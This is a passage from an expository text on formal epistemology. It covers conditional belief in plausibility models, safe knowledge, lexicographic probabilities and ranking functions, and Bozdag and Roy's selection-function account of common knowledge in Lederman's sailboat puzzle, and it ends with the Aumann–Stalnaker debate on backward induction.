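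Adding states would not be enough to restore the AGM postulate, since the coin model already has two tails states. The postulate would hold only if Ann's cell contained a tails state, and then she would no longer know that the coin landed heads. In general, an agent with consistent beliefs on every logically possible condition cannot know that any such condition is false, so she knows only logical truths. A theory that uses this rule for conditional belief therefore cannot have both the AGM postulate and irrevocable knowledge of ordinary facts.

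Even an agent who knew no facts about the coin or the bet would have contradictory beliefs on some conditions. Suppose Dan has seen nothing and believes that Bob bet. If his plausibility order is the same throughout his cell, he knows that he believes this, so he believes everything on the condition "Dan does not believe that Bob bet". AGM avoids such cases because its belief sets contain only sentences about facts.

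## Answers that do without a selection function

Ann believes everything on the condition of tails because her cell contains no tails state. A selection function avoids this by selecting states outside the cell. A modeller can instead put tails states inside the cell and accept a weaker kind of knowledge. Another option is to represent Ann's beliefs by probabilities or degrees of disbelief that distinguish between states she is certain are not actual.

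### A wider cell and a weaker kind of knowledge

Suppose the modeller puts all four states of the coin model in one cell and ranks them h1, h2, t1, t2, from most to least plausible. Ann still believes that the coin landed heads and that Bob bet, because h1 is ranked first. The most plausible tails state is t1, so conditional on tails she believes that Bob won $10, and she does not also believe that he did not.

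She no longer knows irrevocably that the coin landed heads, but she can still know it defeasibly. If h1 is actual, every truth she could learn holds at h1, so h1 remains the most plausible state whatever she learns. If h2 is actual, every truth she could learn holds at h2, so the most plausible state left is h1 or h2, and the coin shows heads at both.

A belief is safe if it is true at every state at least as plausible as the actual one. The safe beliefs are exactly those an agent would keep after learning any truth. Baltag and Smets develop the idea in a chapter of Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)* (2008).

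| Actual state | States at least as plausible | Does Ann know that the coin landed heads? | Does she know that Bob bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | h1 | yes | yes |
| h2 | h1, h2 | yes | no, it is false |
| t1 | h1, h2, t1 | no, it is false | no, although it is true and she believes it |
| t2 | all four | no, it is false | no, it is false |

At t1 Ann rightly believes that Bob bet, but learning a certain truth would mislead her. "Bob bet if and only if the coin landed tails" is true at h2 and t1. If she learned it, she would move from h1 to h2 and conclude that Bob had not bet.

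Baltag and Smets call a truth dangerous if learning it would lead someone to give up a true belief. Suppose Alice believes that a covered coin lies heads up, and she trusts Bob not to look while she is out of the room. The coin does lie heads up, but Bob has looked. If Alice now learns that Bob knows the coin is heads up if it is, she will conclude that it is tails up, because she finds that easier to believe than that Bob cheated. So her original belief was true but not safe.

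After Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Keith Lehrer and others proposed that knowledge must also withstand new evidence. Baltag and Smets point out that this can mean two things. Belief that withstands all true evidence is safe belief. If the evidence can include misinformation, only belief in what is true throughout the cell withstands it, and the result is irrevocable knowledge. Baltag and Smets use both notions in one logic.

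The wide-cell model is close to the one Stalnaker proposed for games in 1996, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*. In his model, each player has a single order that covers all the worlds he cannot tell apart, including those his beliefs exclude. The worlds compatible with his beliefs tie at the top, so the model needs no separate belief relation. Knowledge defined from this order obeys the logic S4.3. Whatever a player knows is true, and he knows that he knows it, but he may not know that he does not know something. At t1, for example, Ann does not know that the coin landed heads, since it did not, but she believes that she knows it.

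Anyone who believes that she knows something irrevocably does know it, because her cell is the same at every state in it. This creates the puzzle of the "perfect believer". It seems natural that people who are sure of something believe that they know it. But if knowledge is irrevocable, they do know it, so nobody is ever sure of a falsehood. If knowledge is safe belief instead, the natural assumption holds and this conclusion does not follow.

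Stalnaker also objects that players with infallible beliefs, besides having nothing to revise, could not believe that another player is rational unless that player's rationality were a necessary truth.

Weakening knowledge has drawbacks too. At h1, Ann then knows both what she saw and what she only guessed, so knowledge no longer separates the two. Some results in game theory also rely on the stronger notion. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event, and Stalnaker notes that the proof needs information cells of the irrevocable kind.

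The main drawback here concerns the tails states. Ann's order is the same throughout her cell, so she has the same beliefs at every state in it, and she believes at t1 and t2 that the coin landed heads. In the original model she saw tails at those states, but now she has misread the coin there. On the condition that the coin landed tails, she believes that she is mistaken, which suits "if it landed tails, I misread it" but not "if it had landed tails, I would have seen tails". The states where she sees tails have to lie in another cell, since her beliefs there are different, so on the condition "the coin landed tails and I believe that it did", she still believes everything, as Dan did on a condition about his own beliefs.

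The same happens with any other condition that is false throughout the wider cell. If the modeller adds a state where the coin lands on its edge, but leaves it outside the cell, then conditional on the coin landing on its edge, Ann believes both that Bob won and that he did not. The modeller can avoid this by including the state in the cell, but then Ann no longer knows irrevocably that the coin did not land on its edge.

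### Probabilities on conditions of probability zero

Karl Popper, Alfréd Rényi and Arló Costa avoid dividing by zero by taking conditional probability as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* also attributes this approach to Bruno de Finetti. Baltag and Smets argue in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (2008) that a probabilistic account of belief revision needs a theory of this kind.

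A Popper function assigns a number P(F | E) to every pair of propositions. It has two main properties:

- For each condition E, the numbers P(F | E) either form an ordinary probability distribution that gives E probability one, or are all equal to one.
- P(F and G | E) = P(F | E) × P(G | E and F).

The product rule agrees with ordinary division when P(F | E) is above zero. When P(F | E) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(G | E and F), which is true for any value of P(G | E and F). So if Ann gives tails probability zero, her other probabilities leave her free to assign any probability to Bob's winning given tails.

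Game theorists often use a conditional probability system. The modeller lists the conditions that matter and gives each a probability distribution, subject to the product rule. Another option is a lexicographic probability system, which is a sequence of ordinary distributions. To find a probability on a condition, one uses the first distribution that gives the condition a positive probability. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

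Let e be a fifth state, where Bob bet and the coin landed on its edge. Ann might have these two distributions:

| State | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| h1: heads, Bob bet | 0.9 | 0 |
| h2: heads, no bet | 0.1 | 0 |
| t1: tails, Bob bet | 0 | 0.6 |
| t2: tails, no bet | 0 | 0.4 |
| e: edge, Bob bet | 0 | 0 |

- On the condition that the coin landed tails or Bob did not bet, the first distribution applies, because it gives h2 probability 0.1. Ann is then certain of h2.
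- On the condition of tails, the first distribution gives zero and the second gives one. Ann gives probability 0.6 to Bob's having won $10.
- On the condition that the coin landed on its edge, both distributions give zero, so neither provides an answer. If we turn the system into a Popper function, every proposition has probability one on this condition, including "Bob won" and "Bob did not win".

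Bas van Fraassen calls conditions of the last kind abnormal, and Gkikas (2015) compares this notion with several other accounts of conditional belief. The modeller can make the edge normal by adding a third distribution that gives e probability one. If every state has positive probability in some distribution, the only abnormal condition is the impossible one. But then there is no contingent proposition that Ann would hold on to under every supposition.

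The probabilities also distinguish what Ann saw from what she guessed. At h1, heads has probability one given any true condition, whereas "Bob bet" falls to 0.9 given some true conditions, such as that the coin landed heads. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* develops a probabilistic version of safe belief along these lines, which it calls a degree of safety. Stalnaker's game models also include probabilities, which he combines with the order, and he notes that the result is equivalent to a lexicographic system.

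Ann's choices can reveal which states she puts in which distribution. *The semantics of preference-based belief operators* (Asheim and Søvik 2003) starts from her preferences between bets. She considers h1 infinitely more likely than t1 if no prize at t1, however large, could outweigh the smallest improvement at h1. She still cares about t1, so if two bets pay the same at both heads states, she prefers the one that pays more at t1. A state is Savage-null if she does not care what a bet pays there. In the example only e is Savage-null.

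The continuity axiom of ordinary decision theory rules out such preferences. Ann prefers a ticket that pays $1 at h1 to one that pays $1 at t1, and prefers the t1 ticket to nothing. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of getting the h1 ticket be worse than the t1 ticket, but Ann prefers any chance of the h1 ticket to the t1 ticket. Asheim and Søvik show that adding the axiom makes every state that is infinitely less likely than another Savage-null, leaving only one level.

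They also allow the actual state to be Savage-null, whereas Stalnaker's order always includes it. If the coin really did land on its edge, Ann would have no distribution to adopt when she found out. This cannot happen in an epistemic-plausibility model, because the actual state is always in the cell.

### Infinite degrees of disbelief

Wolfgang Spohn represents an agent's beliefs by giving each state a number, its rank, that measures how strongly she disbelieves it. A state she does not disbelieve at all has rank 0. The ranks also show how much evidence it would take to change her mind, which an ordering of the states alone does not.

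Most authors use only finite ranks, sometimes with a single infinite rank for impossibility. With one infinite rank, t1 and t2 would both have it, so Ann could not rank one above the other. Finding her beliefs given tails would also require subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, like dividing zero by zero.

Hunter (2016) uses many infinite ranks in *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*. In one example, a dog's owner gives rank 0 to states where the dog is neither overweight nor able to fly, rank 10 to those where it is overweight but cannot fly, and rank ω to those where it can fly. The number ω is the first after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Further levels begin at ω·2, ω·3 and so on.

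Each report that the dog is overweight adds 2 to the rank of each state where the report is false, and one then lowers the ranks so that the smallest is 0 again. After five reports the owner no longer believes that the dog isn't overweight, and after a sixth she believes that it is. No finite number of equally strong reports that the dog can fly will convince her that it can. Hunter calls a claim nearly counterfactual for an agent if no report of finite strength would make her believe it.

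The owner can still have opinions about flying dogs and change them. Suppose she thinks dogs have solid bones, so a flying dog with solid bones has rank ω and one with hollow bones has rank ω + 1. Someone tells her that if her dog can fly, it has hollow bones. Hunter applies this report only at the levels where flying is possible. A report of strength 2 raises the flying dog with solid bones to ω + 2, above the one with hollow bones. On the condition that her dog can fly, she now believes its bones are hollow, and her beliefs about ordinary dogs stay the same.

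This approach fits Ann well. She might give h1 rank 0, h2 rank 1, t1 rank ω and t2 rank ω + 1. Then no ordinary testimony would persuade her that the coin landed tails, but a single report could change her mind about the bet. Conditional on tails, she believes that Bob won.

However, Hunter's way of combining ranks does not always produce this assignment. Suppose Ann already thinks before the toss that Bob has bet, so h1 and t1 have rank 0 and h2 and t2 have rank 1. Seeing heads adds ω to the ranks of the tails states. Since the new number goes on the right, t1 gets 0 + ω and t2 gets 1 + ω. Both sums equal ω, because adding an item to the front of an endless list leaves the same kind of list. The two states now tie, so Ann has no view on whether Bob would have won. If she had become certain of heads before forming her opinion about the bet, the ranks would be ω and ω + 1, and she would still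 have a view. Hunter notes that the order of revisions matters and that recent information carries more weight. But seeing the coin gives Ann no reason to lose her earlier opinion about the bet.

Hunter does not claim to model strictly counterfactual conditions. An observation of infinite strength could still make the owner believe that her dog flies. On this account, Ann would find tails very hard to believe, but her information does not rule it out for good.

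### Listing the admissible conditions

In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) use a framework of Joseph Halpern's that covers probabilities, ranks and several other measures of belief. They ask how little one needs to assume about belief to prove a version of Aumann's theorem that replaces common knowledge with common belief to a high degree.

A conditional plausibility measure assigns a value to each proposition on each admissible condition. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other, so the measure can leave open whether Ann finds Bob's winning more or less plausible than his not winning. It must satisfy four requirements. On any admissible condition, the condition itself has the highest value and the impossible proposition has the lowest. A proposition never has a higher value than one that follows from it. A proposition's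 value depends only on the part of it that is compatible with the condition.

The modeller lists the admissible conditions, which Pacuit and Yang interpret as the propositions that someone can learn. If a condition is on the list, everything that follows from it must be too. In what they call acceptable models, if "Bob bet" has more than the lowest value on the condition of tails, then "the coin landed tails and Bob bet" must be on the list. The list must also include each agent's information cells.

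If the edge is not on the list, Ann has no beliefs conditional on it, which seems better than believing everything. The impossible condition can never be on the list unless all values are the same, because the impossible proposition would need both the highest and the lowest value conditional on itself.

Ann's present beliefs are her beliefs conditional on her cell. Adding tails to that condition makes it impossible and therefore inadmissible. Conditioning on tails instead of her cell gives a definite answer, but it is the answer she would have given if she had learned only that the coin landed tails.

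### Which conditions still have no answer

| Approach | Conditions without a definite answer | What happens on them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider cell with defeasible knowledge | those false throughout the cell, including any on which Ann's own beliefs would be different | she believes everything | the modeller, except that Ann's knowledge of her own beliefs limits the cell |
| Lexicographic probabilities | those with probability zero in every distribution | every proposition has probability one, or none has a probability | Ann, if the distributions represent her preferences |
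| Infinite ranks | those true at no state in the model | undefined | the modeller, who chooses the ranks and the rule for changing them |
| Conditional plausibility measures | those not on the list | no proposition has a value | the modeller, within the rules for the list |

The definite answers these four approaches give may still be wrong, because each approach ranks t1 against t2 the same way whichever state Ann is in. In the story about Bob's toothache, t2 should come first for what Ann would believe on learning that the coin landed tails, but t1 should come first for the counterfactual.

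The lexicographic example shows the same problem numerically. Ann's probability that Bob bet is 0.9, but conditional on tails it is 0.6. The 0.6 is reasonable if she would treat his glumness as evidence against a bet on learning that the coin landed tails, but the right value for the counterfactual is 0.9, which imaging also gives. A modeller can set the value in the second distribution to 0.9, but then Ann will have the wrong probability if she learns that the coin landed tails.

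## Plausibility models with a selection function added

Bozdag and Roy leave Ann's cells and plausibility order as they are and add a selection function to the model. Ann still knows irrevocably that the coin landed heads, but she also has definite beliefs on the condition that it landed tails. The function f takes a state and a condition and returns a single state. At s, an agent believes F on condition E if and only if

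best(E ∩ cell(f(s, E))) ⊆ F.

The standard rule looks for the most plausible E-states in the agent's cell at s. This rule looks for them in her cell at f(s, E). For Ann at h1, it works as follows:

1. From h1, f selects t1 on the condition of tails, because Bob placed his bet before the toss.
2. Ann's cell at t1 is {t1, t2}, because there she has seen tails.
3. Tails is true at both states, and she ranks t1 above t2.
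4. Bob wins at t1, so she believes on the condition of tails that he won $10. She does not believe that he didn't.

If Carol, the second witness, ranks t2 above t1, then by the same rule she believes that Bob won nothing. The two women can therefore disagree about tails, which the standard rule did not allow. The new rule is still vacuous for a condition that is true at no state in the model, such as the coin's landing on its edge.

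Selecting t2 instead of t1 would have made no difference, because both states are in the same cell. The function picks a cell, and Ann's plausibility order then determines her conditional belief.

### The sailboat

Bozdag and Roy devised the rule for a puzzle about what is public between two people. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage, and each has a button. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with a boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who pressed pays $100. On this occasion, the new mast is 300 cm tall.

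Everyone would agree that it is public between Roman and Columba that the mast is taller than 100 cm. On the usual analysis, a fact is public among ideal reasoners when it is common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on. Lederman argues that Roman and Columba do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

His argument starts by supposing that people are 80% accurate at judging which of two masts is taller when their heights differ by 3%. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. Roman knows this, so for all he knows, for all Columba knows, the mast looks about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps the height is about 97 cm, and one more step leads from how the mast looks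 to how tall it is. So at some level in the hierarchy of knowing that the other knows, the players do not know that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

Lederman concludes that publicity is not common knowledge, and he doubts that the cases we call public share any psychological feature. His explanation is that the players press their buttons because they have learned from experience that people usually do their part when some pattern of actions is plainly best for everyone. Bozdag and Roy accept that the players lack common knowledge but think a different notion captures publicity.

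### Reasons to believe in place of knowledge

That notion comes from Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. He called it common knowledge, and later regretted the name because it involves no knowledge. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, describes Lewis's reasons to believe as normative relations between people and propositions, not states of mind. For Lewis, F is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

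- everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone that F.

A indicates F to someone if, were she to have reason to believe that A holds, she would thereby have reason to believe F. In the sailboat case, A is the shared view of the stage, and F is that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lewis argued that A then produces reasons at every level:

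1. Roman has reason to believe A, and A indicates F to him, so he has reason to believe F.
2. A also indicates to him that Columba has reason to believe A.
3. He has reason to believe that she shares his background information and his standards for drawing conclusions. So A indicates to him that she, too, has reason to believe F.
4. He therefore has reason to believe that she has reason to believe F. The same steps lead to the next level, and so on.

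Lewis did not prove the third step. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden later supplied axioms for it, and Bozdag and Roy adopt their version. Vromen derives the step in a logic that treats reasons as objects that can be combined. There, A indicates F to Roman if he has a reason to believe that A implies F. It would be too weak to require only that if he has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe F, because A would then indicate to him everything he has reason to believe, even things unrelated to A. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, objects that Lewis's definition is too strict because it requires one state of affairs to support the whole hierarchy, although people might have different true reasons for each level.

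Lederman's argument does not carry over to reasons because someone can have a reason to believe something without having ruled out the opposite. Bozdag and Roy use a fixed margin of error m, which I set at 10 cm. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall. He also has reason to believe that if it is 290 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 280 and 300 cm. But he has no reason to believe that it is 290 cm tall, so he cannot draw the conclusion about Columba. Iterating what Roman and Columba cannot rule out leads to heights below 100 cm, whereas iterating what they have reason to believe stays at 300 cm.

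This argument uses conditional reasons at every step, including some conditional on the mast being 90 cm tall. Both players know that it is not, so the standard rule would make those reasons vacuous.

### The butterfly

Bozdag and Roy build a model in which the players have such reasons but lack common knowledge. It starts with five states. The order now represents which states a player has reason to consider more plausible, and each player ranks c as the most plausible of the states they cannot distinguish from it.

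| State | Height of the mast | Roman's cell | Columba's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 300 cm | {c, u1, u2} | {c, v1, v2} |
| u1 | 290 cm | {c, u1, u2} | {u1} |
| u2 | 310 cm | {c, u1, u2} | {u2} |
| v1 | 290 cm | {v1} | {c, v1, v2} |
| v2 | 310 cm | {v2} | {c, v1, v2} |

At u1 Columba would know the exact height, but her eyesight is not good enough for that. So Bozdag and Roy add two states to her cell there, one at 280 cm and one at 300 cm, both less plausible to her than u1. At those new states Roman would know the exact height, so they add two more states to each of his cells there, and continue without end. The resulting model is shaped like a butterfly, with the five original states as its body, c at its centre, and the added states as its wings. Every cell now contains a top-ranked state and two others, one 10 cm lower and one 10 cm higher, except where the lower height would be negative.

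The cells in the table depend on a charitable reading of Bozdag and Roy's definition, which places two states in the same cell if they are comparable in the player's order. In Roman's order, c is comparable with both u1 and u2, but u1 and u2 are not comparable with each other. Read literally, the definition implies that at u1 he can rule out u2 but not c, while at c he can rule out neither u1 nor u2, so his cells would overlap. But Bozdag and Roy also describe the relation as an equivalence whose classes are the connected parts of the order, so a cell should contain every state that a chain of comparisons can reach.

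*Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets 2015) defines cells this way, but also requires the order to compare any two states in a cell. Demey calls this local connectedness, and needs it to define conditional belief in terms of knowledge and safe belief. The model here can meet the requirement by letting u1 and u2 tie, which changes nothing else because c still ranks above both.

The full model has a butterfly for each height, and Bozdag and Roy call the collection a flutter. On the condition that the mast is k cm tall, f leads from any state to the centre of the butterfly for k. Bozdag and Roy treat an unconditional reason as a reason on a condition that is trivially true. On that condition, f leads to the centre of the butterfly for the mast's height at the starting state.

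### Five facts about the players

Bozdag and Roy derive five facts about c, the centre of the butterfly for 300 cm.

| What holds at c | Why |
|---|---|
| Both players know that the mast is 290, 300 or 310 cm tall. | Their cells contain only these heights. |
| Each has reason to believe that it is 300 cm tall. | The trivial condition leads from c to c, which both rank first. |
| At every level, they have reason to believe that it is within 10 cm of 300, and so taller than 100. | Each further level leads back to c. |
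| For any k, on the condition that it is k cm tall, they have reason at every level to believe that each has reason to believe that it is. | The centre of the butterfly for k is just like c, with k in place of 300. |
| They do not have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm. | Twenty steps, alternating between Roman's cells and Columba's, lead from c to a state where it is exactly 100 cm tall. |

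Reasons at every level are thus consistent with a failure of common knowledge. However, only one of the five facts depends on the selection function f. The other four would still hold under the standard rule, because c is the most plausible state in both players' cells at c. The fact about an arbitrary height k requires f because the standard rule is vacuous for heights outside the players' cells.

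The result also requires each player to have reason to believe in one exact height. Suppose Roman and Columba found all three heights in a cell equally plausible. Roman would then have reason to believe only that the mast is between 290 and 310 cm tall, and that Columba has reason to believe only that it is between 280 and 320. Each level would widen the range by another 10 cm in each direction. By the twentieth level the range would include 100, so the chain of reasons to believe would end, just as the chain of knowledge does.

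Lederman can press this point, since he thinks his premises remain at least as plausible when "justifiedly believe" replaces "know". Bozdag and Roy reply that the players' evidence may best support 300 cm, even though it is too weak to rule out 290 cm. That is reasonable if the best-supported height counts as something the players have reason to believe. But people who know their eyes can be wrong by 10 cm might well say they have reason to believe only that the height is within some range.

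### Knowledge that a supposition can set aside

Under the standard rule, Ann believes what she knows on every condition, so she believes that the coin landed heads even on the condition that it landed tails. Under the new rule, on the condition that it landed tails, she believes that it landed tails and does not believe that it landed heads. Supposing something known to be false is useful only if the supposition can set that knowledge aside.

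Baltag and colleagues read the standard definition of knowledge from conditional belief as the rejection of a revision. The definition fits how Ann would treat a report of tails, but it also stops her from supposing tails. The new rule separates her knowledge from her supposition, because her knowledge depends on her cell at h1 and her supposition on her cell at t1.

Bozdag and Roy need their separate operator for knowledge because knowledge cannot be defined in terms of conditional reasons in these models. If we remove the wings from every butterfly, every statement at c about heights and reasons keeps its truth value, because f always leads to a centre and each player ranks the centre first. But some statements about knowledge change. With the wings in place, for all Roman knows, Columba cannot rule out that the mast is 280 cm tall. Once they are removed, he knows that she can rule this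 out.

Bozdag and Roy's definition allows a selection function to set aside too much, though. It allows f to lead from h1 to t2 on the condition that Bob did not bet. Ann would then believe, on that condition, that the coin had landed tails. But the condition is compatible with everything she saw, so supposing it gives her no reason to doubt that the coin landed heads.

### Whether Roman knows his own reasons

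In an epistemic-plausibility model where the plausibility order is the same at every world in a cell, an agent knows what she believes conditional on any proposition. When the selection function f is added, Roman can lose some of this knowledge.

At c, Roman has reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall. At u1 the mast is 290 cm tall, so the trivial condition leads to the centre of the butterfly for 290. At u1 he therefore has reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall, and no reason to believe that it is 300. Since he cannot tell u1 from c, he does not know at c that he has reason to believe it is 300 cm tall, and he does not know at u1 that he has reason to believe it is 290.

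This happens because f, given the trivial condition, always leads to the centre for the true height, so at every state in the flutter both players have reason to believe in exactly the true height. The margin of error limits what they know but never gives them reason to believe in a wrong height. If Roman knew what he had reason to believe, he could work out the exact height of the mast from that.

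His reasons can even conflict with his knowledge. At each of u1, c and u2, his cell includes a state where the mast is 310 cm tall, so he knows at u1 that he cannot rule out 310. But at the centre of the butterfly for 290, his cell contains only 280, 290 and 300, so at u1 he has reason to believe that he *can* rule out 310.

Bozdag and Roy take the reasons in their model to be subjective, and they suggest reading a player's cell as his total evidence. Roman has the same total evidence at c and u1, so it is hard to see why his reasons should differ. One could reply that reasons in Lewis's sense are not states of mind, so a person may have reasons without knowing it, but this seems not to fit the subjective reasons in Bozdag and Roy's model.

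The sailboat case does not require this loss either. Lederman stresses that his premises limit only what each player knows about the other's mind, and he constructs a model in which it is common knowledge that a player who knows something knows that he knows it. He also distinguishes the mast's actual height from how tall it looks to each player, whereas a state in the butterfly specifies only the actual height. If the mast still looks 300 cm tall to Roman at u1, he should have reason at u1 to believe that it is. The standard rule gives this result because c is the most plausible state in his cell.

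### One function for both players

The trivial condition is true at u1, so centering would require f to select u1. Bozdag and Roy point out that their function satisfies Success but not centering.

Both players also use the same f. That would be natural if f represented an objective relation of closeness between states, but it is less natural if f represents how each player makes suppositions. A single function could not represent both the father and the son in Bonanno's comic strip, for example. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) avoids this problem by adding counterfactual states to a model, each of which belongs to one agent, one actual state and one event.

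Finally, f accepts only the trivial condition and atomic ones, such as "the mast is 90 cm tall". Bozdag and Roy need no others for their five facts. But the most important condition for someone deciding whether to press the button is that the mast is not taller than the test. This covers every height up to 100 cm, so f would have to choose among about a hundred butterflies, and the definition provides no way to choose. The definition also excludes conditions about the players' attitudes, such as that Columba misjudged the mast.

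### What she believes and what she would believe

Bozdag and Roy read their formula as "the agent has a reason to believe that, given E, F", which they distinguish from "given E, the agent has a reason to believe F". The formula fits the second reading better. It first applies the selection function, then uses the agent's cell and order at the selected state. This in effect evaluates the standard conditional belief there, so the formula describes what she would believe on condition E if E were true.

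It therefore gives the selection-first answers for the mislabelled taps and for Bob's toothache. On the condition that Ann turned on the tap marked cold, she believes that the water was hot. On the condition that the coin landed tails, she believes that Bob had not bet. She actually believes, however, that the water would have been cold and that Bob would have won.

The formula improves on plain selection-first belief in one respect. It keeps only the states where E is true, so Ann can never believe that the labels are right on the condition that they are wrong.

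None of this affects the sailboat example, because the selection function leads to the same centre from every state when the condition is a height. Starting from the actual state therefore gives the same result as starting from the states that fit a player's beliefs, so Bozdag and Roy's two readings coincide in the case they chose.

### Constraints that repair the function

Bozdag and Roy claim only that, given the idealizations of the sailboat case, their model makes their informal argument precise. They do not offer a general theory of reasons to believe or of Lewisian common knowledge, or an alternative to existing formal accounts. The model does not explicitly represent Lewis's state of affairs A or his conditions. They mention that one could instead define f by general constraints, such as Success and centering.

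Centering would restore part of Roman's knowledge of his reasons. Given the trivial condition, f would then select u1 at u1, and at every world in his cell he would have reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall. But he would still not know all his conditional reasons. Given the condition that the mast is 290 cm tall, f would select u1 at u1 but could still select the other butterfly at c.

A stronger repair comes from Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*. He wanted to represent what a player thinks he would have known if some hypothesis had been true. Each player has a function of his own that takes one of his cells and a hypothesis and returns another of his cells. The hypothesis can be any proposition that is true at some state, and the function must meet two requirements:

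- The hypothesis is true somewhere in the new cell.
- If the hypothesis is true somewhere in the player's present cell, the new cell is the present one.

Because the function takes a cell rather than a state as input, it returns the same result at all the states a player cannot tell apart. The player therefore knows what he thinks he would have known. Samet makes this an axiom because he takes a hypothesis to be something the player forms in his actual state of mind. *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning* (Halpern 1999) shows that an ordinary counterfactual operator and a knowledge operator are enough to define Samet's notion of hypothetical knowledge, given assumptions about how the two interact.

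Samet's function can replace f in Bozdag and Roy's rule, which then uses the most plausible E-states in the cell that Samet's function returns. The resulting rule agrees with the standard one whenever the condition is compatible with what the agent knows, and uses another cell only when it is not.

| Agent and condition | Standard rule | Bozdag and Roy's f | Samet's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
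| Ann at h1: the coin landed tails | everything | Bob won | Bob won |
| Roman at c: the mast is 90 cm tall | everything | he has reason to believe that it is 90 | he has reason to believe that it is 90 |
| Roman at c: the mast is 290 cm tall | he has reason to believe that it is 300 | he has reason to believe that it is 290 | he has reason to believe that it is 300 |
| Ann at w1: she turned on the tap marked cold | everything | the water was hot | the water was cold, if the function returns the cell she expects |
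| Ann at h1, with Bob's toothache: the coin landed tails | everything | Bob had not bet | Bob had not bet |

The row for 290 cm shows a drawback. Roman cannot rule out 290, so his function keeps him in his present cell, where u1 is the only state with that height. The mast still looks 300 cm tall to him there, so on the condition that it is 290 cm tall, he accepts that height but concludes that he has misjudged it. Bozdag and Roy's fact about an arbitrary height k therefore fails for 290 and 310. This matters little, because their informal argument requires only that each player have reason to believe in a height within 10 cm of the true one, and 300 is within 10 cm of 290.

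The row for Bob's toothache is still wrong about what Ann now believes would have happened. Samet's function has to return the cell {t1, t2}, the only one in which tails is true, and there Ann ranks t2 above t1. Samet asked what a player would have known, and that order is the right one for that question. But Ann's opinion that Bob would have won rests on what she now believes about his bet, which a rule that uses only her cell after the selection leaves out.

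## Moves that players know will not be made

Samet devised his function for games, where a player's plan usually covers positions that the plan itself prevents the game from reaching. To judge such a plan, we have to ask what the players would think and do at a position they all know will not be reached. Game theorists disagreed for years about the answer, and Halpern used a selection function to show why they disagreed.

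### A game with three moves

Ann moves at position p1, Bob at p2 and Ann again at p3, and each sees every move the other makes. At each position the player can go down, which ends the game, or across to the next position. Halpern analysed this game in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000), and Pacuit and Roy give its payoffs in *Epistemic Game Theory* (2012) as follows.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
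|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down at p1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob goes down at p2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann goes down at p3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody goes down | 3 | 3 |

Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, with a point for each position, a branch for each move and the payoffs at the tips. A strategy specifies a move for every position where the player would have the turn. Ann has four strategies and Bob has two. One of Ann's is "down at p1, across at p3", although she never reaches p3 if she goes down at p1. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) calls this definition "overdefined" and describes reduced strategies, which leave out the positions that a player's own earlier moves exclude. But Bob's best move at p2 depends on what Ann would do at p3, so a full analysis of the game needs her plan for p3 even if she means to stop at p1.

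Backward induction works out the strategies from the end of the game:

1. At p3, Ann gets 3 by going across and 0 by going down, so she goes across.
2. At p2, Bob therefore gets 3 by going across and 1 by going down, so he goes across.
3. At p1, Ann therefore gets 3 by going across and 2 by going down, so she goes across.

Both players get 3. The same procedure works for any finite game in which the players see all earlier moves. It gives each player exactly one strategy if no player gets the same payoff from two different endings.

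### Rationality at positions that play does not reach

In 1995, Aumann proposed a model to examine whether rational players must follow backward induction. A state in his model specifies a strategy for each player. Each player has information cells and always knows her own strategy. She is rational at a position if there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from that position on. This requirement is weak because it rules out only choices she knows to be worse. She is substantively rational if she is rational at all her positions, including those she knows play will not reach.

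Suppose Ann plans to go down at p1 and both players know it, so they know that play will not reach p2. "Bob is rational at p2" then means that if play reached p2, Bob would choose rationally there. If we read this as a material conditional, it is true whatever Bob plans to do at p2. The standard rule for conditional belief doesn't help either, because it makes Bob's beliefs conditional on play reaching p2 vacuous.

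A state specifies each player's strategy, meaning what they would do at every position, so Bob can know, at a state where Ann goes down at p1, that she would have gone across at p3. But the state does not specify what Bob would believe about Ann if he saw her go across at p1. Aumann judges Bob's plan for p2 by what Bob knows at the actual state, whereas Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would know if play reached p2.

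### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Aumann proved that if substantive rationality is common knowledge, players follow the strategies given by backward induction. His theorem covers finite games without ties in which players see all earlier moves. Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern (2003) recounts, in the abstract of a talk on his paper, that both were right and that they stated their theorems at the same round table at a 1998 conference, apparently using the same definitions.

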